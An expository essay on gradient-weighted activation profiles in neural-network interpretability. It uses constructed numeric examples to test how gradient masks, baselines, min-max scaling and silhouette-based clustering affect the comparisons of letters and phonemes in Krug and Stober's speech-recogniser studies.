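# Gradient-weighted activations: how masking what a prediction does not use affects comparisons between layers and models

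## What does it mean to weight activations by gradients?

Gradient weighting is a technique from interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher records the values that the network's internal units produce for some input, multiplies each value by a measure of how much the output would change if that value changed slightly, and analyses the products instead of the original values. This shrinks the values of units with little influence on the output towards zero. Some researchers use the technique to explain a single prediction, and others use it to compare how a network processes different kinds of input, such as different speech sounds.

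### A network with three hidden neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. One common function turns negative sums into zero, so many neurons have zero activation for any one input. A layer's representation is the pattern of its activations over a set of inputs.

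Consider a constructed example: a network that sorts snippets of recorded speech into two classes, the vowel "o" and the consonant "t". Between input and output lies one hidden layer with three neurons. For one snippet their activations are 5, 2 and 0, and the network computes a score for each class from them:

- "o": 0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 4
- "t": 0 × 5 + 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2

A class score like this is called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials. Here, this gives about 88% for "o" and 12% for "t".

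A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output, called the target, changes when one activation changes slightly. Here the target is the logit for "o". Raising the second neuron's activation by 0.01 raises this logit by 0.02, so that neuron's gradient is 2. The first neuron's gradient is 0 and the third's is 4. These gradients equal the weights in the sum above because nothing else lies between these neurons and the output. With more layers in between, the gradients usually differ from input to input, and software computes them layer by layer, starting from the output. Gradients also depend on the target. For the "t" logit, the same three neurons have gradients of 0, 1 and −1.

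The first neuron shows why gradients are useful. It is the most active of the three, but setting it to 0 or 500 changes neither logit. Someone who looked only at activations would probably think it was the most important neuron in the layer. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Krug (2024) gives this reason for weighting, explaining that average activations characterise a group of inputs but are "independent of whether the activations are relevant for the network prediction".

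### Three ways to use a gradient

Researchers do at least three different things with gradients, and they often run them together.

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investor who puts 100,000 dollars into one asset and 1,000 into another. A linear model predicts the capital after ten years as 1.05 times the large investment plus 10 times the small one. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital in the small investment. But multiplying each gradient by the amount invested reverses the ranking, because the large investment contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the small one only 10,000.

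Multiplying each value by its gradient takes the size of the value into account. For a hidden layer this is activation times gradient, and in the constructed network it gives 0, 4 and 0 for the three neurons. These products add up to 4, which is exactly the "o" logit. An attribution is a number for how much an input or activation contributed to an output, and *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses the word only for methods whose numbers add up, at least approximately, to the output. In the constructed network, setting a neuron to zero also lowers the logit by exactly that neuron's product. This is rarely true in real networks. Ancona and colleagues prove that the products match the effect of removing features, for every possible set of features, only where the model behaves linearly.

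The third neuron shows the difference between the gradient and the product most clearly. Its gradient is the largest in the layer, but its activation is 0, so its product is also 0. The output would respond to this neuron if it became active, but the neuron contributed nothing to this prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models, calling the gradient "sensitivity" and the product "saliency". Krug, however, uses "saliency" for the gradient itself, so it is safer to go by a paper's formula than by its terms.

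Most of this work concerns inputs (pixels or words), but it extends easily to hidden neurons. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, split the network at the layer of interest, treat everything below the split as preprocessing, and apply the attribution method to the upper part as if the layer's activations were its inputs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents what is probably the best-known method that weights hidden activations by gradients, which produces heat maps over photographs. For each feature map (the grid of activations that one image filter produces), the method averages the gradients of a class logit over all positions and multiplies the map by that average. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

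A gradient mask works on groups of inputs, whereas activation times gradient works on one input at a time. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, built one for a speech recogniser. They first average a layer's activations over all inputs in a group, such as all snippets of one speech sound, which evens out differences between speakers. They then subtract the average over the whole data set, because some neurons are active for nearly every input. The result is the group's activation profile. Separately, they average the gradients over the same group and rescale them to between 0 and 1 to get the mask. Multiplying the profile by the mask gives the masked profile.

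The constructed network shows how much this differs from activation times gradient. Suppose the average activations are 5, 2 and 0 over all "o" snippets, and 3, 1 and 1 over the whole data set.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation for "o" | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the "o" logit | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Activation profile | 2 | 1 | −1 |
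| Gradient mask | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Masked profile | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Both kinds of weighting remove the first neuron, but they treat the third differently. Its attribution is 0, while its entry in the masked profile has the largest absolute value. This happens because a profile subtracts the average activation, so a zero in it means "as active as usual" rather than inactive. The third neuron is less active than usual for "o", and the output is sensitive to it. A masked profile therefore describes how a group differs from the average, with the most weight on differences to which the target is sensitive, rather than listing what produced the prediction.

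Multiplying a neuron's average activation by its average gradient can also give a different result from multiplying the two for each input and then averaging. The constructed network hides this difference because its gradients never vary. Suppose a neuron has activation 10 and gradient 0 for half of a group, and activation 0 and gradient 1 for the other half. The product is 0 for every input, but the averages are 5 and 0.5, and their product is 2.5. A neuron can therefore have a sizeable weighted value for a group even though it contributed nothing to any member of it.

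Krug and Stober use all three operations in one analysis, applying the mask last. To align recordings in time, they find the moment when the product of activation and absolute gradient peaks, since "predictions can be highly sensitive to changes in inactive neurons". At the input layer they use the absolute gradient alone, because a zero in their normalised sound data does not mean a frequency is absent.

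They call this last step "gradient masking", a phrase with an unrelated meaning in computer security. An attacker who knows a network's gradients can use them to find a tiny change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Some defences hide the gradients or make them useless without making the network any harder to fool. Security researchers regard these defences as failures because attackers can easily get round them. Gradient masking in the security sense is a property of the defended network, whereas the mask used in interpretability changes only the numbers that a researcher has recorded from the network.

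### Comparing representations

The order of neurons in a layer carries no meaning, so researchers cannot read a profile of several hundred hidden neurons by eye. They compare profiles with each other instead. Krug points out that people expect certain similarities even in data they cannot interpret. For example, they expect a spoken "a" to resemble a spoken "e" more than a "t", and a cat to resemble a lion more than an elephant. If the distances between a network's profiles match these expectations, this is some evidence that the network has learned sensible distinctions. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two profiles.

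Dozens of groups produce hundreds of pairwise distances, which clustering can summarize. Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each profile as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The merges form a tree. Clusters with several members need a rule for measuring the distance between them. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other.

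Four constructed profiles lie on a line: "o" at 0, "u" at 1, "t" at 5 and "k" at 7. The vowels merge at distance 1 and the consonants at distance 2. The two pairs then merge at distance 7, the gap between "o" and "k". We get clusters from the tree by choosing a distance threshold and keeping only the merges below it. A threshold of 3 gives two clusters, vowels and consonants, while a threshold of 1.5 gives three, because "t" and "k" no longer merge.

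How good are these clusters? The silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced, compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the item is close to the rest of its cluster and far from other clusters, a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it would fit better in another cluster. An item alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. For "t" in the two-cluster solution, *a* is 2 and *b* is the mean of 5 and 4, so *s* = 2.5 / 4.5, or about 0.56. The average over all four sounds is 0.72.

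Raising or lowering the threshold changes the average even when the profiles stay the same; at 1.5 it falls to 0.39. A silhouette score therefore means little without its threshold, and Krug and Stober average over five thresholds. If every distance shrinks by the same factor, *a* and *b* shrink together and *s* stays the same. A mask can therefore change the score of a given set of clusters only by shrinking some distances more than others.

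### Encoding and use

In the earlier network with three neurons, a second group of snippets could contain the same vowel "o" from different speakers and have an activation profile of −2, 1 and −1. The first group's profile was 2, 1 and −1, so the two profiles differ only in the first neuron, and the distance between them is 4. Multiplying both profiles by the mask reduces the distance to 0.

Both numbers are correct. The layer encodes something about who is speaking, and a program that read the first neuron could tell the two sets of speakers apart, but the "o" logit does not depend on that information. The distance of 0 therefore does not show that the layer represents both groups alike.

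This matters a great deal in some applications. Krug mentions an image recogniser that ideally would not distinguish people by skin colour, and adds that a difference in its internal representations does not necessarily mean that its outputs discriminate. Raw profiles of such a network might show a layer separating people by skin colour, while masked profiles of the same layer show hardly any separation. A reader who saw only the two cluster diagrams could not tell that they measured different things.

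A comparison of layers, groupings or models after weighting may therefore describe either what the layer encodes or what the chosen output uses. The two are easier to tell apart in the constructed example, where a gradient of 0 means that the neuron has no effect. In a trained network, a small gradient is only an estimate of that lack of effect, and masked distances are often reported without the raw distances that would show the mask's influence.

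## Where was the problem noticed?

Krug and Stober noticed the problem in 2020. Their gradient-masked profiles showed a smaller difference between two groupings of the same speech data than unmasked profiles had shown two years earlier, and they thought the mask was the most likely cause. They mention this in only two sentences, while discussing whether a speech recogniser that outputs letters also learns to tell speech sounds apart.

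### Letters and phonemes

The recogniser's input is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how strong each of 128 frequency bands is at each moment of a recording. The network has 11 layers of filters that slide along the time axis, and each filter produces one activation per moment. The output is a series of letter scores, which a separate decoder turns into text. The training data came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

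English spelling often differs from pronunciation. The letter "a" stands for different vowels in "cat" and "father", while "c" and "k" can stand for the same consonant. The network's training used no labels for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, but identifying the phoneme first and then choosing a letter would be a sensible way to do the task. *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug, Knaebel and Stober, 2018) investigated whether the network does this.

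They computed an activation profile for every letter and every phoneme in each layer, then clustered the letter and phoneme profiles separately. If phonemes form clearer clusters than letters in some layer, that layer's activations probably follow sound more closely than spelling.

LibriSpeech has no phoneme labels, so the researchers trained another network on a pronunciation dictionary and used it to translate the letters into phonemes. The labels therefore reflect a word's usual pronunciation and may be wrong for a particular speaker.

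### Profiles without a mask

Averaging over recordings blurs the network's response when the same sound comes slightly earlier in one snippet than in another. The 2018 method removed time from the profiles. The researchers averaged each filter's activations at each moment, subtracted the average over all data, and sorted the results by size. Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* that a sorted profile describes whether and how strongly each filter responds to a group, but not when. The researchers then clustered the profiles using Euclidean distance, complete linkage and a fixed distance threshold.

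Krug, Knaebel and Stober found that the clusters reflected similarities between phonetic categories. They presented the work in December 2018 at IRASL, a workshop on interpretability and robustness in audio, speech and language. Summarising the work in 2020, Krug and Stober wrote that the network represented phonemic categories well from layer 10 onwards, and that the phoneme clustering identified more subcategories than the letter clustering. Phonemic categories include vowels and plosives (consonants such as "p" and "t", made by releasing blocked air).

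### The same network with a mask

For the 2020 study, Krug and Stober kept the trained network and the data so that the results would be comparable, but replaced sorting with alignment. For every snippet and every layer, they computed the activations and the gradients for the predicted letter. They then cropped both series to the same window, centred on the moment when absolute gradient times activation was largest, so that each gradient stayed matched to its activation.

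This alignment came from an earlier paper about spectrograms, *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition* (Krug and Stober, 2018). The alignment assumes that a letter occurs at the moment that matters most for its prediction. The 2020 analysis therefore used gradients twice, first to align the snippets and later to make the mask.

With the snippets aligned, Krug and Stober computed the masked profiles described in the previous section. They rescaled the average gradients to between 0 and 1 but did not subtract an overall average, because after subtraction a zero would no longer mean "no influence".

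They do not give the formula for this rescaling, and the choice of formula matters when some average gradients are negative. Suppose three neurons have average gradients of −2, 0 and 2. Rescaling so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives a mask of 0, 0.5 and 1. This removes the first neuron, although the output is sensitive to it, and keeps half the value of the second, which has no influence. Rescaling the absolute values instead gives 1, 0 and 1, as we'd want from a mask that removes activations irrelevant to the prediction.

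The clustering again used Euclidean distance and complete linkage, but with five thresholds in each layer, at the 75th, 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the distances. Three quarters of the distances are at or below the 75th percentile threshold.

In the deeper layers, phonemes had higher silhouette scores than letters at every threshold. The phoneme scores fell from the input layer to layer 5 and were highest in layer 9. Krug and Stober inspected the layer 9 clusters and found that they were large and not separated by phonemic category. Recognisable categories appeared only from layer 10, where the score was lower.

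They suggest that the drop from layer 9 to layer 10 probably comes from the number of neurons. Layers 10 and 11 are much wider than the others, which changes how the distances are distributed. In the closely related network that Krug and Stober described in 2018, the narrow layers have 256 neurons and the wide ones 2,048. If this explanation is right, the peak in layer 9 is weak evidence of where the network represents phonemes. They conclude that silhouette scores are unsuitable for finding the exact layer where meaningful categories emerge, and that phoneme similarity is not the strongest influence on the neurons' responses.

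Other results in the paper suggest that masked profiles contain real information about sounds. In the input layer, where a profile can still be read as a spectrogram, the vowels of "father" and "cat" both have a band of high intensity at around 700 Hz. A second band is at around 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat". These bands are formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels, and Krug and Stober say the patterns match their expectations well.

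They also picked the five neurons in the second layer that responded most to the vowel of "cat" according to its masked profile. Then they used the network without the mask to search for an input that would drive these neurons as strongly as possible. The resulting input had high intensities at about 700 and 1,900 Hz. So the neurons they picked using the mask were relevant, at least in this early layer. The same method gave unnatural patterns in deeper layers, where the comparison of letters and phonemes matters most.

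### The smaller gap

Krug and Stober confirmed both findings from 2018. Phonemic categories were visible from layer 10, and phonemes again formed more subcategories than letters. But the difference between letter and phoneme clustering was smaller than before. They write that this is "most likely" an effect of gradient masking, which "scales down a lot of prediction-irrelevant values".

The paper does not quantify the change. The remark follows a discussion of the layer 10 cluster diagrams, so it probably refers to how similar the letter and phoneme clusterings look, not to a difference in silhouette scores.

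The explanation holds only if the mask suppresses many values, and the paper has some evidence that it does. Without a mask, the average spectrogram for "t" has a pattern across the whole stretch of time that the network can use for a prediction. The masked version keeps only the parts around the centre. This evidence comes from comparing pictures in the input layer, but it's reasonable to expect strong suppression in hidden layers too.

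But the mask would narrow the gap only if it removed more of what separates phonemes than of what separates letters. Shrinking all distances equally would change neither the percentile-based clusters nor their silhouette scores.

The gradients always come from the predicted letter, even when activations are grouped by phoneme. The vowels of "cat" and "father" usually lead to the same letter, "a", so some activations that distinguish the two vowels may have little effect on the score for "a". The mask would then shrink those activations and move the two vowels closer together. If this happened with many phonemes, the phoneme clusters would resemble the letter clusters more closely.

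On this account, the 2018 and 2020 results could both be correct, because the masked profiles would leave out distinctions between sounds that the network encodes but hardly uses to choose a letter. The smaller gap would then not be evidence that the network encodes phonemes less clearly than the 2018 study suggested.

### What else changed between the studies?

The mask was not the only difference between the two analyses.

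| | 2018 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | Letter recogniser, LibriSpeech | The same |
| Phoneme labels | Translated from letters | The same |
| Treatment of time | Averages sorted by size | Snippets aligned by gradient and activation |
| Gradient mask | None | Averaged gradients, rescaled to 0–1 |
| Distance and linkage | Euclidean, complete | The same |
| Cluster threshold | Fixed distance | Five percentiles |
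| Values in the output layer | Probabilities | Not stated |

The network, the data and the labels stayed the same, so we can rule out retraining or a better phoneme translation as the cause. The other changes are harder to rule out.

Replacing sorting with alignment can change distances a lot, even when no mask is used. Here is a constructed example, which leaves out the subtraction of the overall average. One filter responds to two snippets of "t" with short bursts, 0, 4, 0, 0 for the first and 0, 0, 4, 0 for the second. Their average is 0, 2, 2, 0, which becomes 0, 0, 2, 2 after sorting. The same filter responds to every snippet of "s" with a longer and weaker burst, 0, 2, 2, 0, which also becomes 0, 0, 2, 2, so the distance between "t" and "s" is 0. If we instead align the two "t" bursts at the second moment, their average is 0, 4, 0, 0, and the distance from "s" is about 2.8.

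Alignment might also favour letters over phonemes, because it centres each snippet on the moment that matters most for the predicted letter, which may not be when the phoneme occurs. Letter profiles could then become sharper while phoneme profiles stayed somewhat blurred, and the gap between them would narrow. Misalignment is common even in networks that predict phonemes directly. In the deeper of two such networks, Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues found that alignment raised the share of snippets with the predicted phoneme at the centre from 3.6% to only 38.8%, so many snippets still contribute to the average at the wrong moment.

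The thresholds are another possible cause, since changing a threshold can change the silhouette score even when the profiles stay the same. A fixed distance and a percentile can cut the same tree at quite different heights, and the effect may differ between letters and phonemes.

The output layer has a separate problem because its 2018 profiles used softmax probabilities. When a network is almost certain of a letter, that letter has a probability near 1 and all others have probabilities near 0. The profiles of any two letters then differ by about 1 in two places, so the distance between them is about √2, or 1.41. Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues report that the 2018 letter profiles did have almost identical distances in the output layer, and they switched to logits for this reason.

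When all items are equally far apart, each is as far from its own cluster as from any other, so its silhouette score is 0. This affects phonemes less, because a phoneme with several spellings produces a mixture of letter probabilities, and some of these mixtures can be more alike than others. Using probabilities could therefore have made letters look worse than phonemes in the 2018 output layer. If Krug and Stober had already switched to logits by 2020, that alone could have narrowed the gap in that layer, but it would not explain a smaller gap in the hidden layers.

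Any of these changes could have contributed, and they could also have worked against each other. For instance, alignment might have widened the gap while the mask narrowed it by more. Krug and Stober report no run in which they removed only the mask, so their explanation is a conjecture. I think it is plausible, mainly because the mask depends on letter predictions, but comparing two papers that differ in several ways doesn't justify calling it "most likely".

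In her 2024 thesis, Krug presents the method as a series of steps, some optional. She names averaging, normalisation and alignment as the critical steps and evaluates them in detail. She describes masking in a short section, but the table of contents lists no separate evaluation of it. For speech recognition, she takes up the analysis by Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, who tested the alignment against annotated recordings but did not compare clusters with and without the mask.

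## How does a mask change distances and clusters?

The mask formula, which the 2020 paper left out, is in Krug's 2024 thesis. For every activation in a layer, she takes the absolute value of its gradient for each input and averages these values over the group. If *g* is the average for one activation, its weight in the mask is

*m* = (*g* − min *g*) / (max *g* − min *g*)

where min *g* and max *g* are the smallest and largest of these averages in the layer. This way of rescaling is called min-max scaling. The smallest average gets a weight of 0 and the largest a weight of 1. Multiplying each entry of the activation profile by its weight gives the masked profile.

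Here is a constructed group of two snippets in a layer with three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first snippet | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gradient, second snippet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average absolute gradient | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Activation profile | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Masked profile | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 has the largest entry in the activation profile and the smallest average gradient, so the mask removes it.

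Each group gets its own mask, because the averages and their extremes are computed only from that group's inputs. Two masked profiles can therefore differ because the activations differ or because the masks differ.

### Profile differences and mask differences

Simple algebra separates these two causes. For one neuron, let *m* be group A's mask weight and *p* its profile entry, and let *n* and *q* be the weight and the entry for group B. The difference between the masked entries is

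*mp* − *nq* = ½(*m* + *n*)(*p* − *q*) + ½(*p* + *q*)(*m* − *n*)

When we multiply out the right-hand side, *mq* and *np* cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers. The part before the plus sign, which I'll call the profile term, is the difference between the profiles times the average weight. Weights are at most 1, so this term is never larger than the original difference. The rest, the mask term, is the difference between the weights times the average profile entry. It can be large even when the two profiles are identical.

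The next table applies the equation to three neurons of a larger constructed layer. The layer's other neurons have profile entries of 0 for both groups, so they don't affect the distances.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile entries of A and B | 4 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Mask weights of A and B | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Raw difference | 4 | 0 | 2 |
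| Profile term | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mask term | 0 | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| Masked difference | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

For neuron 1, the mask shrinks a difference that the target is barely sensitive to, as people usually expect. Neuron 2 responds identically to both groups, but its masked entries differ by 2.4. For neuron 3, the two terms cancel, so a real difference in activation disappears even though the neuron has at least half of the full weight in both groups.

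The mask reduces the Euclidean distance between the groups from 4.47 to 2.43. Neuron 2 accounts for 97% of the squared masked distance, although its activations don't distinguish the groups at all. Someone who saw only the two distances would probably conclude, wrongly, that the mask had removed irrelevant differences and left the relevant ones.

Masking can move two groups further apart only in neurons where their profile entries have the same sign, meaning that both groups activate the neuron more than usual or both activate it less. If the entries have opposite signs, weights between 0 and 1 move both towards zero and so towards each other.

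The mask term is not necessarily an error. The target is much more sensitive to neuron 2 for group A than for group B, which may reflect a real difference in how the network uses the neuron. But this is a difference in gradients, and a researcher who reads masked distances as distances between activations will mistake it for a difference in activations. The masks can also differ solely because the two groups' gradients belong to different targets, such as the scores of different letters.

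### The baseline starts to matter

Researchers subtract a baseline to get an activation profile. Krug's default baseline is the average of the group profiles rather than the average over the whole data set, which stops a group with very many inputs from dominating. She shows with a small example that subtracting a baseline does not change the Euclidean distances between unmasked profiles. This is true of any baseline, because the same values are subtracted from both profiles.

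When groups A and B have separate masks, the difference between their masked profiles can depend on the baseline subtracted before masking. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 10 in both groups, and mask weights of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. With a baseline of 10, both profile entries are 0 and stay 0 after masking. With a baseline of 4, both entries are 6, and the masked entries are 6 and 3, a difference of 3. Without any subtraction, the masked entries are 10 and 5, a difference of 5.

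If the baseline is an average over the whole data set, adding recordings of other sounds can change the masked distance between two groups whose own recordings stay the same, but not the unmasked distance. Krug's pipeline subtracts the baseline before applying the mask, which is the better order. A neuron that is highly active for every group then has entries near 0, so differences between the groups' masks have little effect on it.

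With only two groups and her default baseline, the two profiles are exact opposites, so their average is 0 in every neuron and the mask term vanishes. This doesn't happen in general with the dozens of groups in a speech analysis.

### Different clusters from one shared mask

If all groups share the same mask, the mask term disappears and no distance can grow, but the clusters can still change completely. In a constructed example, a layer has two neurons and four groups have the profiles A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 4) and D = (1, 4). The first neuron separates A and C from B and D by 1, and the second separates A and B from C and D by 4.

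Without a mask, the obvious clusters are AB and CD. Group A is 1 away from B, 4 away from C and √17, or about 4.12, away from D. In the silhouette formula, *a* is 1 and *b* is the average of 4 and 4.12, or 4.06. A's score is (4.06 − 1) / 4.06, or 0.75. The four points form a rectangle, so the other three groups have the same score.

Now suppose the target is much less sensitive to the second neuron, and the shared mask is (1, 0.1). The profiles become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.4) and (1, 0.4). A is still 1 away from B, but only 0.4 from C and 1.08 from D. If we keep the clusters AB and CD, *b* is now 0.74, less than *a*, and the score is −0.26, which means each group would fit better in the other cluster. The pairs AC and BD now form the best clusters, with a score of 0.61.

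The table adds two further masks for comparison:

| Shared mask | Score of AB and CD | Score of AC and BD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | −0.36 |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0.1) | −0.26 | 0.61 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.49 |

The clusters switch when the second neuron's weight is 0.25, which shrinks its difference of 4 to 1 and turns the rectangle into a square. Nothing special happens in the network at this weight. A small error in a weight near 0.25 would be enough to exchange one set of clusters for the other, while at any weight well above 0.25 the clusters would stay AB and CD.

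The last row shows that a mask can also make the original clusters look clearer. This mask shrinks the first neuron's values, which separate the members of each pair, and leaves the gap between the pairs almost unchanged. Whether a mask strengthens, weakens or replaces a clustering depends on which neurons differ within clusters and which differ between them.

A published silhouette score would show less of this than the table does, because the researchers cluster the masked profiles afresh and so would never compute the −0.26. Suppose they use complete linkage and cut the tree at the 75th percentile of the distances, with the usual interpolation between values. The threshold is then 4.09 without the mask and 1.06 with the mask (1, 0.1). Both cuts give two clusters of two groups, with scores of 0.75 without the mask and 0.61 with it. This looks like a modest loss of clarity, but the mask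 has separated every pair of groups that shared a cluster.

Conversely, a mask can leave the members of every cluster the same while the score changes a lot, as it does between the first and last rows. Telling these cases apart requires the cluster memberships as well as the scores.

### Do smaller values mean weaker clusters?

Krug compares the profiles of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before and after masking. The colour scale runs from −1.0 to 1.0 before masking and from −0.4 to 0.4 afterwards. Many neurons fade to white. Those that keep most of their weight "appear more active in comparison", partly because the colours cover a smaller range of values.

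Krug and Stober suggested that this kind of shrinkage probably explains the smaller gap between letters and phonemes. But the size of the values is a poor guide to the strength of a clustering. A mask that gives every activation a weight of 0.4 isolates the effect of shrinkage, although min-max scaling never produces such a mask because it always assigns a 0 and a 1. This mask reduces all distances between the four groups to 40% of their former size. As Rousseeuw points out, this leaves silhouette values unchanged, so AB and CD still score 0.75.

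Whether we get these clusters depends on the threshold. Take a fixed threshold of 2. Without a mask, A merges with B and C with D at distance 1, but the two pairs would merge only at 4.12, so there are two clusters. After uniform shrinkage, the pairs merge at 1.65, below the threshold, and all four groups form one cluster. The silhouette score is then undefined because it requires at least two clusters. A 75th percentile threshold shrinks with the distances, from 4.09 to 1.64, and leaves the same two clusters.

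The 2018 speech study used a fixed threshold, so masked profiles might well have formed fewer clusters simply because their values were smaller. The 2020 study used percentile thresholds, so smaller values cannot explain the smaller gap it found.

Clusters can also weaken while distances grow. Suppose the four groups belong to a larger data set, and the layer has four more neurons in which all four groups have a profile entry of 2.83. Each group's mask keeps a different one of these neurons, removes the other three, and leaves the original two neurons at full weight. After masking, any two groups differ by 2.83 in two of the added neurons, which alone puts them a distance of 4 apart.

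Euclidean distance combines the mask term with the original distances by adding squares. The distance between A and B rises from 1 to 4.12, and that between A and C from 4 to 5.66. The silhouette score of AB and CD drops from 0.75 to 0.28, although every difference between the unmasked profiles remains at full size. The mask term is roughly the same between all groups, so the original pattern now makes up a smaller part of the total distance.

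The mask term might separate letters more than phonemes. If the researchers group snippets by predicted letter, any two groups have different targets and so probably rather different masks. Two vowels that are both usually spelled "a" mostly share a target, so their masks may differ less. The published results don't show how large the mask term was in either case.

Percentile thresholds avoid the problem of uniform shrinkage, but they depend on how the distances are distributed. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* used the 87th, 90th, 93rd and 96th percentiles because these gave different numbers of clusters for its network, and it warns that a network whose distances have a different range or distribution may need different percentiles. A mask can also change the distribution within a single network, so the 90th percentile may cut the masked tree into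 a few large clusters and the unmasked tree into many small ones. The scores would then partly reflect the choice of percentile.

Krug found that the choice of percentile can hide an expected result. She trained the lower five layers of a network to recognise phonemes before adding layers that predict letters, so layer 5 should have represented phonemes best. Silhouette scores rose sharply from layer 4 to layer 5 at the 93rd and 96th percentiles, but she reports no such rise at the two lower percentiles. She concludes that the method is sensitive to its settings and recommends trying several.

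### What min-max scaling adds

Gradients enter the masked profile only after rescaling, which can enlarge small differences between them and hide big ones. For example, three neurons might have average absolute gradients of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The smallest is 83% of the largest, so the target is about equally sensitive to all three. But because the range is only 0.10, the formula gives them weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, which removes the first neuron altogether.

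Gradients of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.100 become weights of 0, 0.01 and 1. These weights are reasonable as a ranking within the group, since the third neuron has by far the largest gradient. But that neuron gets full weight with a gradient of 0.100, while a gradient of 0.50 gets a weight of 0 in the first set. If the two sets came from different groups, we couldn't tell from the masks which group's prediction was more sensitive overall.

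This may be useful when a researcher only wants to know which neurons matter most within each group. It is a problem when the groups differ mainly in how strongly the target responds to the layer as a whole, because the formula removes that difference before the distance calculation.

Rescaling within groups can also create distances from tiny differences in gradient. Suppose groups A and B both have the profile (10, 10, 1). A's average gradients are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, and B's are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.60. The masks are (0, 0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0, 1), so the masked profiles are (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1). These are 2.83 apart, though the activations are the same and no gradient differs by more than 0.02 between the groups. The formula divides by the range of the gradients, here 0.10, which makes every difference ten times as large, and the mask is then multiplied by the activations. Gradients estimated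 from a small group could easily be off by 0.02.

Dividing each average by the largest one, without subtracting the smallest, would avoid much of this. The weights for A would be 0.83, 0.87 and 1, and those for B would be 0.87, 0.83 and 1. The distance would fall to about 0.47. A zero in this mask would also always mean a gradient of zero.

Krug and Stober wanted zero to still mean no influence after scaling. Min-max scaling of absolute gradients ensures this only when the smallest average is zero. In the speech recogniser, the smallest average is probably close to zero. Each filter has an activation for every moment in the snippet, and Krug and Stober observed that masked values drop to 0 far from the aligned moment, which suggests that the gradients there are also close to 0. In a layer without a time axis, such as the one in the small digit network, every neuron might have some influence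 on the prediction, and the formula would still mask out the weakest.

The largest gradient can also distort the mask. Adding a neuron with an average gradient of 6.0 to the first set above changes the weights of the other three from 0, 0.2 and 1 to 0, 0.004 and 0.02, even though their own gradients stay the same. The 2021 paper notes that gradients can have isolated peaks next to much smaller values, and it averages neighbouring gradients to dampen these peaks. It does this only for the alignment step, so the mask uses the unsmoothed gradients. Averaging over many inputs will even out peaks that occur in different places, but not a peak that recurs in the same neuron at the same moment.

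### Signed or absolute gradients?

The thesis specifies absolute gradients for the mask, but the 2020 and 2021 papers do not specify whether the gradients are absolute or signed. Both papers explicitly use absolute values in the alignment step, which may suggest that the mask used signed gradients. They may also have omitted the absolute values from the description of the mask.

Signed gradients can also cancel each other out when averaged. In the constructed group at the start of this section, neuron 1 has gradients of −0.8 and 0.6, which average to only −0.1. The signed averages for neurons 2 and 3 are 0.1 and 0.3. Min-max scaling turns the three averages into weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, where the absolute version gave 1, 0 and 0.33. The masked profile changes from (2, 0, −1) to (0, 2.5, −3). The signed version removes neuron 1, even though that neuron had the largest gradient in absolute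 value for both snippets.

Cancellation is especially likely in groups whose inputs have different targets. The words "cat" and "kit" begin with the same consonant, but the recogniser should write "c" for one and "k" for the other. A neuron that helps it choose between the letters may have a positive gradient when the target is the "c" score and a negative gradient when the target is the "k" score. The signed average would be small in a phoneme group that contains both words. Snippets grouped by predicted letter all have the same target, so they avoid this source of cancellation. Signed gradients could therefore mask phonemes and letters differently even if the network used the same neurons for both.

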